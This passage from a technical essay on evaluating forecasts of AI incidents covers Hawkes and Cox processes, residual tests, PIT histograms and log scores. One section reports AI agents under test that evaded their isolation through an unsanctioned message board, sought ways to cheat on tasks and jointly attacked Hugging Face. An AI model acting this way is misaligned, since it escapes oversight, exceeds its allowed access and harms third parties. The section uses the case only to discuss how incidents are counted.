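| 52.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The wait that ended on day 41.5 lasted less than ten hours. The expected number of incidents in that time was 0.08 under the constant forecast, but 0.54 under the Hawkes forecast because two incidents had just occurred.

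The Hawkes forecast's u values are spread fairly evenly, and their Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from uniform is 0.14. Under the constant forecast, seven of the twelve values are below 0.12 and four are above 0.8. Their distance is 0.47, above the 1% critical value of about 0.45. The count test can't distinguish the forecasts because both have an expected count of exactly twelve incidents.

A long record would show the same pattern. If triggered incidents follow within hours and background incidents are weeks apart, about half of the constant forecast's rescaled intervals are close to 0 and the other half average 2. The mean of all the intervals is still 1, but the variance is about 3.

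### Where clusters come from

Incidents can cluster because one leads to another, as when criminals copy a scam that worked. A Hawkes process describes this directly.

Incidents can also share a cause. A new model or a newly discovered flaw may produce dozens of incidents, none of which leads to any other. A forecaster who knows the release date can raise the rate from that day, and a Poisson forecast may then be exactly right. Without that knowledge, the forecaster can only infer the higher rate from the incidents. A Poisson process whose rate is itself random is called a Cox process.

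A prominent case prompts journalists to look for similar ones, so press attention can make recorded incidents cluster even when the harms themselves do not. In a forecast of recorded incidents, this is real triggering that the intensity should include, but it distorts a forecast of harm.

Finally, a database may split one event into several entries. If events follow a Poisson process and each creates a random number $K$ of entries, the variance of the number of entries divided by its mean is

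$$\frac{E[K^2]}{E[K]}.$$

For example, suppose nine events in ten create one entry and the tenth creates six. The ratio is then 4.5/1.5 = 3, so the variance is three times what a Poisson forecast implies. Abraham and colleagues counted about 5,300 reports for the 1,200 incidents in the AIID as of October 2025, or 4.4 per incident. If the AIID had opened a new entry for every report, the ratio would have been at least 4.4.

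Careless handling of dates can also create false clusters. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, simulated Poisson events, grouped each second's events under one timestamp, and gave them random times within a single millisecond. A Hawkes model fitted to these events had a branching ratio of about 0.86, although no event had triggered another. If an editor entered a week's cases every Friday, an analyst using the entry clock would make the same mistake by spreading them over Friday alone.

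### One attack or 700 agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

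This could count as one incident or as 700. The agents' actions were far from independent. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake, which is a shared cause. Once the board existed, agents that found it joined collective projects, and the attack grew out of one of those projects, which is closer to triggering. A forecast of misbehaving agents has to model this dependence, though a forecast of attacks can ignore it.

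Even an analyst who counts attacks has to decide where each one ends. METR's investigation left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. An editor could record these events and what the investigation covered as one incident or as three or more.

Whether related attacks count as one incident or several hardly affects a forecast of 362 incidents a year, but it can decide whether a forecast of severe incidents passes. A Poisson forecast of one severe incident every ten years gives about a 10% chance of at least one in a given year, and about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more. The forecaster therefore needs to define in advance what counts as one incident, including how to treat later attacks by the same agents.

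### What clustering does to a count

Clustering makes totals less predictable, and for a Hawkes process we can work out by how much. Let $K$ now be the size of a cluster, meaning one background incident and everything it triggers, directly or indirectly. With branching ratio $\alpha$, a background incident directly triggers a Poisson number of others with mean $\alpha$, and each of those starts a similar cluster of its own. Therefore

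$$E[K] = 1 + \alpha E[K], \qquad \operatorname{Var}(K) = \alpha E[K^2].$$

Solving these gives $E[K] = 1/(1-\alpha)$ and $E[K^2] = 1/(1-\alpha)^3$. Background incidents follow a Poisson process, so the formula for split entries applies, and the variance of a long-run count divided by its mean is

$$\frac{E[K^2]}{E[K]} = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) derives the same ratio from the correlation between event rates at different times. The other columns below come from the matching normal approximation for long-run counts in Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015).

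| Branching ratio | Variance divided by mean | Coverage of a 90% Poisson interval | False rejections by a 5% count test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 81% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 59% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 38% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 26% | 70% |

With a branching ratio of 0.5, the variance of the incident count is four times its mean. If 100 incidents are expected, a 90% Poisson interval runs from about 84 to 116, but the actual count falls inside it only 59% of the time. An interval that covers 90% runs from about 67 to 133.

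A count test that allows for this variance needs about four times as many incidents as a Poisson test to reach the same power. To detect a true rate 20% above the forecast with 80% power, it needs about 860 expected incidents instead of 215, and 860 incidents would take 2.4 years to accumulate at the AIID's 2025 pace. With one year of data, it reaches 80% power only if the true rate is at least about 32% above the forecast or 27% below it, compared with 15% above or 14% below under Poisson variation.

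For rare incidents, the requirement only doubles. A period with no incidents also has no clusters, and with a branching ratio of 0.5 there are half as many clusters as incidents. If clusters are short compared with the period, the forecast number of incidents must therefore be about six, instead of three, for a count of zero to reject the forecast at the 5% level.

These figures are for periods much longer than a typical cluster. Shorter periods show less excess variance because they cut clusters apart. For exponential decay at rate $\beta$, the covariance formula in Laub and colleagues implies that the ratio for a period of length $W$ is

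$$1 + \left(\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2}-1\right)\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-x}}{x}\right), \qquad x = \beta(1-\alpha)W.$$

If the branching ratio is 0.5 and an incident's effect fades over about ten days ($\beta = 0.1$), the variance-to-mean ratio is 1.07 for daily counts, 1.5 for weekly counts, 2.4 for monthly counts and 3.8 for yearly counts. An analyst who estimated this ratio from weekly counts and used it for a yearly forecast would make the forecast much too narrow.

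The cause of the clustering matters when a forecaster extends a forecast to a longer period. Suppose one forecaster uses a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.5, and another uses a Poisson process but is unsure of its rate by about 17%. At an expected count of 100, both forecasts have a standard deviation of about 20. At an expected count of 400, the standard deviation is 40 for the Hawkes forecast and about 72 for the other. The difference arises because clusters average out over a long period, while an error in the rate persists throughout.

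### Triggering or a changing background

Hardiman and Bouchaud turn the variance formula around to estimate the branching ratio from counts:

$$\hat\alpha = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}.$$

This formula is simple but misleading if the background rate changes. Suppose incidents follow a Poisson process whose rate rises steadily from 20 to 40 a month over a year. The variance of the twelve monthly counts would be about 2.2 times their mean, and the formula would give a branching ratio of about 0.33, even though the true value is zero.

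Fitting a full Hawkes model doesn't solve the problem. Filimonov and Sornette simulated price changes in a US stock index futures contract as a Poisson process, using each day's observed average rate, so no event triggered another. When they fitted Hawkes models with a constant background rate to two-month stretches of the simulated data, the estimated branching ratio was close to 1, although the true value was 0. The fitted models still passed the residual tests.

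Rescaling uses the intensity only along the record that occurred. If a Hawkes intensity rises to 1.05 per day after one incident and falls to 0.51 before the next, we can draw a background curve that follows the same path. The curve gives the same residuals as the Hawkes model and assigns the same probability to the record.

The explanations make different predictions for other records. The Hawkes model specifies how the incident rate would have changed if the incidents had come at different times, whereas the background curve would have stayed the same. The curve is a forecast only if someone could have drawn it in advance.

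The difference also matters for prevention. If incidents trigger one another with a branching ratio of 0.5, preventing one incident prevents one more on average. If the cluster comes from a flawed AI model, preventing one incident doesn't affect the others, but fixing the model helps prevent them all.

Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, showed how much the estimated branching ratio can depend on the background rate. They fitted models to price movements in Japanese stock index futures over 122 trading sessions, averaging about 2,090 movements per session. The average branching ratio was 0.81 with a constant background rate and 0.41 with one that could vary over time.

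In this case the residuals did help. Omi and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each session and then tested whether the 122 p-values were uniform. The flexible background passed, while the constant background and one made of straight lines between half-hourly points failed. The straight-line background did pass when tested only on sessions without large price swings.

The flexible model passed the test, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because fitting a model makes its residuals look too good, and this model's background rate was more flexible than most. The model also used later events to estimate the rate at each moment, which Omi and colleagues say makes the method unsuitable for live estimation.

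Researchers with far more data than the AIID contains still disagree about the branching ratio. For US stock index futures, Hardiman and Bouchaud argue that the best-fitting stationary Hawkes model has a branching ratio of 1. Filimonov and Sornette defend estimates of 0.7 to 0.8 and attribute values near 1 largely to day-to-day shifts in activity. Hardiman and Bouchaud's estimate approaches 1 only as the counting window grows, and they acknowledge that the estimate treats slow changes in activity as triggering.

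AI incident data have the same problem, since the AIID's total rose by 55% in a year. Fitting a Hawkes model with a constant background rate would probably attribute part of that growth to triggering. At a minimum, an analyst should compare that model with a Poisson model whose rate can grow and a Hawkes model whose background rate can grow.

### Data that could separate them

Triggered incidents follow their triggers at characteristic delays, so the timing of incidents contains some information about triggering. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, tested whether this information is enough to distinguish a burst of triggering from a surge in incidents with outside causes. In some simulated records, the branching ratio rose temporarily from 0.65 to 1.35. In others, it stayed at 0.65 while the background rate rose fivefold.

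The method compared models with a burst of triggering, an outside surge, both or neither. It detected a burst of triggering in 71% of the records that had one, but in only 0.5% of the records with an outside surge. It misclassified 12.5% of the triggered bursts as outside surges.

These results depend on knowing how quickly the triggering effect fades. In a version of the test that considered only triggering, false alarms from outside surges rose from 4% to 34% when Sornette assumed that the effect lasted twice as long as it did. Estimating the duration from the data avoided the extra false alarms but reduced detection of real bursts from 79% to 65%.

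Detecting small effects takes a lot of data. Sornette calculates that an analyst needs about 2,000 events during a burst for a 50% chance of detecting a branching ratio of 1.05, even if the analyst knows when the burst began and ended. The same formula gives about 56 events for a ratio of 1.35. A single AIID risk category might have 52 incidents in a year. Because the AIID dates incidents only to the day, an analyst also can't detect delays of a few hours.

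Records of which case led to which would help more than a longer list of dates. Sornette analysed 135 cases from the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory virus, in South Korea. A model with a constant branching ratio estimated that each patient infected an average of 1.77 others. When the ratio was allowed to vary, the estimates were 27.5 for the first patient, 3.9 for patients who fell ill from 17 to 27 May, and 0.05 for later ones.

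Sornette could check these estimates because contact tracers had documented 98 of the transmissions. The documented cases alone gave 26, 2.5 and 0.10, which broadly agree with the estimates, given that about a quarter of the transmissions were undocumented. Separate research had also estimated the usual time between one patient's symptoms and the next patient's, so the model didn't have to infer it from the same dates.

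For AI incidents, the equivalent of contact tracing would be recording which earlier case a perpetrator copied, or which message led one agent to join another. Recording the model version and flaw involved would help identify shared causes. Interviews or court records might show how much time usually passes between an incident and its copy.

A forecaster can also measure possible causes directly. Sadeler Perrin and colleagues developed a Hawkes model whose background rate depends on an observed quantity, and tests of whether that quantity matters. Their example is a brain cell whose activity depends on an animal's location as well as on the cell's own recent impulses. For AI incidents, the quantity might be the number of people using a model. The forecaster must know the quantity before the time being forecast, and enough of its changes must be unrelated to earlier incidents.

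New data can also distinguish between the explanations. After a burst, a forecaster using a Hawkes process with fast decay expects the rate to return to the background level within days, while one who blames a flawed AI model expects it to stay high until the developer fixes the model. If both publish their intensities before the next month begins, the betting formula given earlier can be used to compare them.

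### Evidence from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the closest well-studied parallel to AI incidents, and researchers often model them with Hawkes processes. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) note in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* that attacks come in bursts when someone discovers a vulnerability or when malware spreads between connected systems. Only the spread of malware clearly involves one attack triggering another, since a vulnerability is a shared cause that many attackers can exploit independently.

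Callegaro and colleagues cite a study of data breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, in which Hawkes models represented the dependence between breaches more realistically than Poisson models did. They also cite a Hawkes model that takes the publication of vulnerabilities into account. The comparison with Poisson models is good evidence that breaches cluster, but weaker evidence that one breach triggers another, because a Hawkes model can also outperform a constant-rate Poisson model when the background rate changes. A fairer comparison would use a Poisson model with a changing rate. The residuals of whichever model performs better must still pass the calibration tests.

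Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui (2026) distinguish two routes of infection in *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*. Attacks from outside a company reach its parts according to a Cox process, whose rate depends on how far the infection has spread among other firms. An infected part can also pass the attack to a sister unit with some probability. Modeling this second route requires data on company structure, which a list of attack dates doesn't contain.

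Triggering alone can't explain the ransomware totals that Hillairet and colleagues cite. Publicly reported attacks rose by about 9% in 2024 and by 58% in 2025, to 7,515, which puts the 2024 total at about 4,760. Callegaro and colleagues illustrate their model with parameters that give a branching ratio of 0.6, which makes the long-run variance 6.25 times the mean. At that ratio, a yearly count averaging 4,760 would have a standard deviation of about 172. The increase in 2025 was 16 times that, so the background must have changed or the triggering must have become stronger.

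The 7,515 attacks also came from at most 124 tracked groups, an average of at least 60 per group. If a large group disbands, all its attacks stop at once, so a forecast that treats the attacks as independent will give too narrow a range.

### Several categories at once

Time-rescaling also works for several categories of incident, such as fraud and privacy breaches. Baars and colleagues state the theorem for this case. Each category has its own intensity and compensator, but every intensity may depend on the history of all the categories. If the intensities are right, rescaling each category by its compensator produces independent Poisson processes with rate 1.

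For example, suppose privacy breaches have a background rate of 0.1 a day, and each fraud triggers 0.5 privacy breaches on average, with the effect fading at a rate of 0.5 per day. Privacy breaches occur on days 4 and 12, and a fraud occurs on day 10. The background contributes 0.8 to the rescaled interval between the breaches and the fraud adds 0.32, for a total of 1.12. Leaving out the fraud would give only 0.8.

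Testing each category separately can miss dependence between categories. If a forecaster follows only privacy breaches and its forecasts are ideal given that limited history, the residuals will pass, even though breaches come sooner after a fraud than it expects. To check for this, the analyst can take each category's weekly count, subtract that week's increase in its compensator, and correlate the differences across categories. If the intensities are right given the full history, the expected correlation is zero. With 52 weeks of data, the correlation's standard error is about 0.14, so this check can detect only fairly strong links.

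The theorem doesn't allow incidents in different categories to happen at exactly the same moment. If a cyberattack involves fraud and also exposes private data, an editor might count it in both categories. Each category could still pass its own test, but the two rescaled processes would share an event, so they could not be independent. The simplest solution is to make "fraud and privacy" a category of its own, so that each incident appears only once.

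When a shock raises several rates for weeks, the theorem still applies if the intensities respond correctly. But if every category's forecast misses the shock, they all fail for the same reason, so their failures are not separate pieces of evidence.

Count forecasts for categories have the same problem if they come from one forecast of the total. Suppose a forecaster expects 364 incidents, divides them equally among seven categories, and allows for an error in the overall rate with a standard deviation of 22%. This is the earlier negative binomial forecast with size 20, but with a different mean. Each category's count has a mean of 52 and a variance of 187, of which 135 comes from the shared error, so the correlation between any two counts is 135/187 = 0.72.

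With that correlation, the average error across the seven categories is only about as informative as 1.3 independent errors. An analyst who averaged the seven PIT values and treated them as independent in a nominal 5% test would reject a correct forecast more than 40% of the time.

Incident counts can also be negatively dependent. Suppose the forecaster knows that the total is 100 and predicts only how it divides between two equally likely categories. If one has 60 incidents, the other must have 40, and their PIT values are about 0.98 and 0.02. The second value adds no information, and the two always average about 0.5, however wrong the predicted split was.

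Category counts are independent if the total has a Poisson distribution with a known mean and each incident falls into a category at random. A tester can then pool the counts' PIT values, but including the PIT value of the total as well would count the same evidence twice.

Rosenblatt's transformation is a general solution. The analyst first calculates the PIT value of the total, then that of the first category given the total, then that of the second given the total and the first, and so on. The last category is whatever remains, so it has no PIT value. Seven categories therefore produce seven independent values, one for the total and six for how it was divided. The forecaster has to supply a joint distribution for all the categories, and the analyst has to fix their order before seeing the counts.

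## Forecasts that pass the tests and are still poor

A forecast can pass every test described so far, on complete and accurate data, and still be of little use. It may be much vaguer than necessary, or its errors may cancel out. To find these faults, an analyst needs to split the residuals into groups and compare the forecast with a competing one.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Meteorologists often issue a forecast as a set of simulated outcomes. The rank of the real outcome among the simulated ones then serves as the PIT value. Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable forecasts can still produce a flat histogram of ranks.

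Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned this warning into a simulation. On each of 10,000 occasions they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, to represent the current state of the weather. They then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters predicted it:

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution.
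- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ, but mixes the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster also knows μ, but picks one of three mistakes at random. The forecast is centred half a unit too high, or half a unit too low, or has a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

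All four PIT histograms looked flat. The table also gives the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, so −1.41 is better than −1.75.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 |
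| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 |

The climatological forecaster ignores the weather, so its forecasts are vague, but they are correct given the information it uses. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster are wrong on every occasion. The unfocused forecaster's PIT values run too low when the extra copy is shifted up and too high when it is shifted down, and the two distortions cancel exactly. For Hamill's forecaster they almost cancel, and the distribution of PIT values differs from uniform by at most 0.0032. The critical value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test falls to 0.0032 at about 180,000 outcomes, which would take 500 years to collect at the AIID's 2025 pace.

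Testing PIT values for independence doesn't necessarily reveal a poor forecast. Arnold and colleagues describe a version in which each outcome starts from the previous one, and the unfocused forecaster's PIT values are independent as well as uniform. A forecast that uses only past outcomes can't be wrong in this way, because independent uniform PIT values then imply that it is right given those outcomes. But many incident forecasters also follow the news and watch for product launches, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

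### Calm and busy months

A more extreme version of the earlier example with quiet and busy months shows how much vagueness worsens a forecast. Counts in each kind of month are still Poisson, but quiet months now average one incident and busy months nine. Each month is equally likely to be quiet or busy, independently of the others. As before, one forecaster knows which kind is coming, another always issues the equal mixture of the two Poisson distributions, and a third always issues a single Poisson distribution with the long-run average, now 5.

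| Forecaster | 90% interval | Average width | Actual coverage | Expected log score per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the kind of month | 0–3 or 4–14 | 6.5 | 96% | −1.91 |
| Always the mixture | 0–13 | 13 | 96% | −2.54 |
| Always Poisson, mean 5 | 2–9 | 7 | 43% | −3.75 |

The first two forecasters have uniform, independent randomized PIT values, so no test of those values alone can tell them apart, however many months it covers. Both forecasters' intervals cover more than 90% because counts are whole numbers. The informed forecaster's intervals are half as wide on average, so a company deciding how many people to have on call would much prefer that forecast.

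The log score quickly separates the informed forecaster from the mixture. The difference of 0.63 a month means the informed forecaster typically gives the actual count about 1.9 times as much probability. In the bet described earlier, a dollar staked on the informed forecast against the mixture would typically grow to more than 20 dollars in about five months.

A forecast can have narrow intervals and still be poor. The third forecaster's Poisson forecast with mean 5 has intervals nearly as narrow as the informed forecaster's, but they miss the actual count in more than half of all months. Gneiting and colleagues call the concentration of the forecast distributions sharpness, and recommend the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated.

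An analyst who knows which months were busy can expose the mixture without a score. In calm months, 98% of its PIT values fall below 0.5, and in busy months 98% fall above. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that a forecast is ideal for a given body of information exactly when it uses only that information and its PIT values are uniform and independent of that information. An analyst can therefore also split the residuals by anything the forecaster could have known in advance, such as the release date of a new model.

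If calm and busy months came in long runs, the earlier test for correlation could find the problem without any outside information.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose incidents arrive at a steady 30 a month. A forecaster predicts 36 a month for January to June and 24 a month for July to December. The forecast is 20% too high in the first half of the year and 20% too low in the second, but the yearly total of 360 is right.

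Pooling the PIT values of the waits hides both errors. Too many values are near 1 in the first half and too many are near 0 in the second, but each tenth of the pooled histogram holds between 9.6% and 10.4% of the values. The largest gap from uniform is about 0.009, far below the critical value of 0.072. The variance ratio is 1.08 and the correlation between successive waits is 0.04, both well within the range expected by chance. Of the earlier tests, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on event times is the best at detecting the problem. It would usually reject the forecast, because half of the incidents arrive during the first 60% of the compensator, a gap of 0.10.

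Testing each half-year separately is more direct. If the database records 180 incidents in each half, the count test gives a p-value of 0.013 against the 216 expected in the first half and 0.004 against the 144 expected in the second.

Arnold and colleagues found a real case in day-ahead forecasts of wind speed in the German city of Schwerin. The PIT histogram for 2009 to early 2014 looked close to uniform, but the forecasts were biased throughout, and the direction of the bias reversed at the end of 2011. On the island of Helgoland, temperature forecasts were biased from January to June and fairly well calibrated for the rest of the year. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) found that inflation forecasts also failed in distinct episodes, and that e-values detected some failures that full-sample tests missed.

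Errors can also cancel across categories or forecast levels. For example, a forecast may be too high for fraud and too low for privacy breaches. Or a forecaster may exaggerate the difference between quiet and busy months, predicting 20 incidents in each quiet month when the true mean is 25, and 40 in each busy month when it is 35. Over six months of each kind, the forecast total is right. Sorting the months by forecast reveals the error, because the low months have about 150 incidents against a forecast of 120, and the high months have about 210 against a forecast of 240. This split is always possible because it needs only the forecasts.

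Without the split, an analyst would probably misread the exaggerated forecasts. Over many such months, the histogram of the counts' PIT values would be U-shaped, which usually means that the distributions are too narrow. Hamill points out that a U shape can also indicate conditional bias, a bias that differs from one situation to another. Widening the distributions would flatten the histogram but leave the forecasts exaggerated.

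### What splitting costs

Each split leaves fewer incidents per test and adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest way to limit false alarms is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The table assumes a forecast of 362 incidents a year, divided equally among the groups, and shows how large an error in one group must be for that group's count test to have 80% power at that stricter level.

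| Split | Expected incidents per test | True rate above forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 362 | 15% |
| Two half-years | 181 | 24% |
| Four quarters | 91 | 38% |
| Seven categories | 52 | 55% |
| Twelve months | 30 | 79% |

When a forecast is wrong in several groups at once, it is better to test the groups together. For a Poisson forecast, the analyst can divide the squared difference between the recorded and expected counts in each group by the expected count, then add up the results. If the forecast is right and the groups aren't too small, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group. In the half-year example, the sum is 36²/216 + 36²/144 = 15, which gives a p-value of about 0.0006.

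Even this test loses power if it splits the year into periods shorter than the error lasts. With two half-years, the sum would average about 17, including random variation, against a critical value of 6.0. With twelve months, it would average 27.5 against 21.0, so the forecast would pass much more often.

As with other repeated checks, the analyst has to choose the groups before seeing the residuals. Arnold and colleagues note that planning ahead is difficult because nobody knows when a forecast's errors will change. Calendar quarters, the database's own categories and the level of the forecast are sensible defaults.

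### The log score of an intensity forecast

For a forecast that gives an intensity, the log score over a record of length $T$ is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \lambda(t_i \mid H_{t_i}) - \Lambda(T).$$

The sum rewards high intensity at the moments when incidents occurred. The compensator penalizes every incident expected under the forecast, including those expected during quiet spells. As Montcho, Rue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process*, the absence of events is also information.

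Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues show in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* (2021) that this score is strictly consistent, meaning that the true intensity scores better on average than any other. Forecasters therefore can't expect to gain by publishing an intensity they don't believe.

A score means little without a simple baseline's score for comparison. The table uses the twelve incidents in 100 days, with a constant rate of 0.1 a day as the baseline.

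| Forecast | Sum of log intensities | Compensator | Log score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles on day 60 | −23.47 | 14.0 | −37.47 | 0.16 |
| Twice that rate throughout | −15.15 | 28.0 | −43.15 | −5.52 |
| Forecaster unsure of the rate | −27.19 | 11.0 | −38.20 | −0.57 |
| Constant 0.1 a day | −27.63 | 10.0 | −37.63 | 0 |

The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the gambler's final total in the earlier bets. The first two rows differ by 5.68, which corresponds to the $294 the gambler ended with after betting against the doubled forecast. The gain of 0.16 corresponds to a total of only $1.17, so predicting a doubling on day 60 earned the gambler almost nothing.

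A forecast can improve more on a constant rate when incidents cluster. In the earlier record of twelve incidents in 60 days, the Hawkes forecast scores 6.6 higher than the constant forecast, or 0.55 per incident. Seismologists often convert such gains to bits, as in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts* (2008). Dividing 0.55 by ln 2 gives 0.8 bits per incident. A gain of one bit per incident would mean that the Hawkes forecast typically assigned each incident twice the probability density that the constant forecast did.

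The largest possible gain depends on how much the true intensity varies. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, give the expected gain of the true intensity over a Poisson process with the same average rate $m$, per unit of time, as

$$G = E\left[\lambda \ln\frac{\lambda}{m}\right].$$

In the calm and busy example, this is half of 1 × ln(1/5) plus half of 9 × ln(9/5), or 1.84 a month. That matches the difference between the informed forecaster and the Poisson forecast with mean 5. If incidents arrive at a constant rate, $G$ is zero and no forecaster can beat the baseline in the long run.

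The choice of baseline can change the result. In *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*, the score of a Poisson baseline for earthquakes depended on how its rate was defined. In the 100-day example, a constant rate of 0.12 a day, fitted after the 100 days were over, scores −37.44 and beats every forecast in the table. This comparison is unfair because nobody could have known that rate on day 0. A fair baseline would use last year's rate, or last year's rate plus recent growth.

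Gains per incident are easy to read, but Brehmer and colleagues warn that dividing a score by the number of incidents breaks its consistency. Suppose the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 5, and an analyst averages the score per incident over many months, skipping months with none. Months with few incidents then count too heavily, and a constant forecast of about 3.9 a month scores better than the correct forecast of 5. Forecasters should therefore be ranked by their total scores over the same period.

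### Reading scores and residuals together

A forecast can have a good log score and still fail a calibration test. The hackathon team's median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents. Treated as a constant-rate Poisson forecast, it has a log score about 25 higher than a baseline of 233, the 2024 total. The best possible constant rate, the actual total of 362, would have scored 30.5 higher than the baseline. The team's forecast therefore achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement, although the count test rejects it as a Poisson forecast. It is still the better of the two forecasts, but its distribution should be widened.

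No fixed log score separates good forecasts from poor ones. Zhuang and Sornette explain that a forecast's expected log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) has two parts, the unpredictability of the outcome and a penalty for the difference between the forecast and the truth. The score alone doesn't show how large each part is. In the calm and busy example, the informed forecaster averages −1.30 in calm months and −2.51 in busy ones, though the forecasts are equally right in both. For the same reason, scores from different years or databases aren't comparable.

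Residuals have a known distribution when the forecast is correct, and their histogram can suggest what is wrong with a bad forecast, which a single score can't. It makes sense to use the residuals to find and correct faults, and the log score to decide whether the corrected forecast is better.

The score must also suit the kind of prediction the forecaster made. Researchers have often tested earthquake forecasts by reducing each one to an expected number of events per map cell and scoring it with the Poisson formula. Brehmer and colleagues show that this method compares the expected numbers correctly even when the events aren't Poisson, but ignores everything else in the forecasts. It would give the mixture and the Poisson forecast with mean 5 the same score, because the mixture's mean is also 5. When their full distributions are scored, they differ by 1.2 a month.

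*Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2021) offers scores aimed at a single feature, such as clustering, for cases where users care mainly about that feature. These scores work for any forecast the analyst can simulate.

The log score punishes confident mistakes without limit. A single outcome that the forecast called impossible gives a score of minus infinity, so a crowd forecast with a 0% range could lose everything to rounding. Gneiting and colleagues suggest a gentler alternative, the continuous ranked probability score:

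$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

Here $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution and $y$ is the outcome. A lower score is better. The score is in the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. The four forecasters ranked in the same order under this score as under the log score.

A useful evaluation would report the residual test results, the total log score, the gain over a baseline named in advance, and the average width of the 50% and 90% intervals for a fixed period such as a month. The period needs to be fixed because interval widths for monthly and yearly counts aren't comparable. Poisson intervals get narrower as the forecast rate falls, so a forecast that is too low will look sharp.

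### Severity, causes and policy

A calibrated rate of incidents doesn't describe how bad they are. Suppose the share of AIID incidents that involve a death rose from 2% to 4% while the total stayed at 362 a year. The rescaled intervals would not change, but the expected number of fatal incidents would double from about 7 to 14 a year. It would take about a year and a half for a separate count test on fatal incidents to have 80% power to detect the increase.

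To forecast severity, the forecaster has to add a distribution for how serious each incident will be, given the history and that the incident occurs. Brehmer and colleagues score timing and severity separately and add the results, so the analyst can see when a forecast is good on timing but bad on severity. The analyst can also calculate a PIT value for each incident's severity. Users who worry most about disasters can choose a severity score that gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

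Calibration doesn't show what causes incidents either. The forecaster who knows which months will be busy might rely on the number of AI conferences scheduled, if conferences happen to fall in busy months. The forecasts would be calibrated and sharp, but cancelling the conferences might not prevent any incidents. The forecasts would also fail without warning if conferences and busy months stopped coinciding.

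The effect of a policy is even harder to assess, because it depends on what would have happened without the policy. Suppose a new safety rule takes effect in July, and two forecasters both predict that incidents will fall from 30 to 24 a month. One believes the rule will prevent six incidents a month, while the other expects the same fall without any rule because companies are retiring an unreliable product. Their forecasts are identical, so they get the same residuals and the same log score, and even perfect calibration would not show which forecaster is right about the rule.

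A failed forecast doesn't measure the rule's effect either. If a forecaster who didn't account for the rule predicted 30 incidents a month and the database recorded 24, the residuals would show that the rate was lower than predicted, but not whether the rule lowered it. Estimating the effect would require comparing, for example, similar companies that the rule does and doesn't cover, and arguing that incident rates in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.
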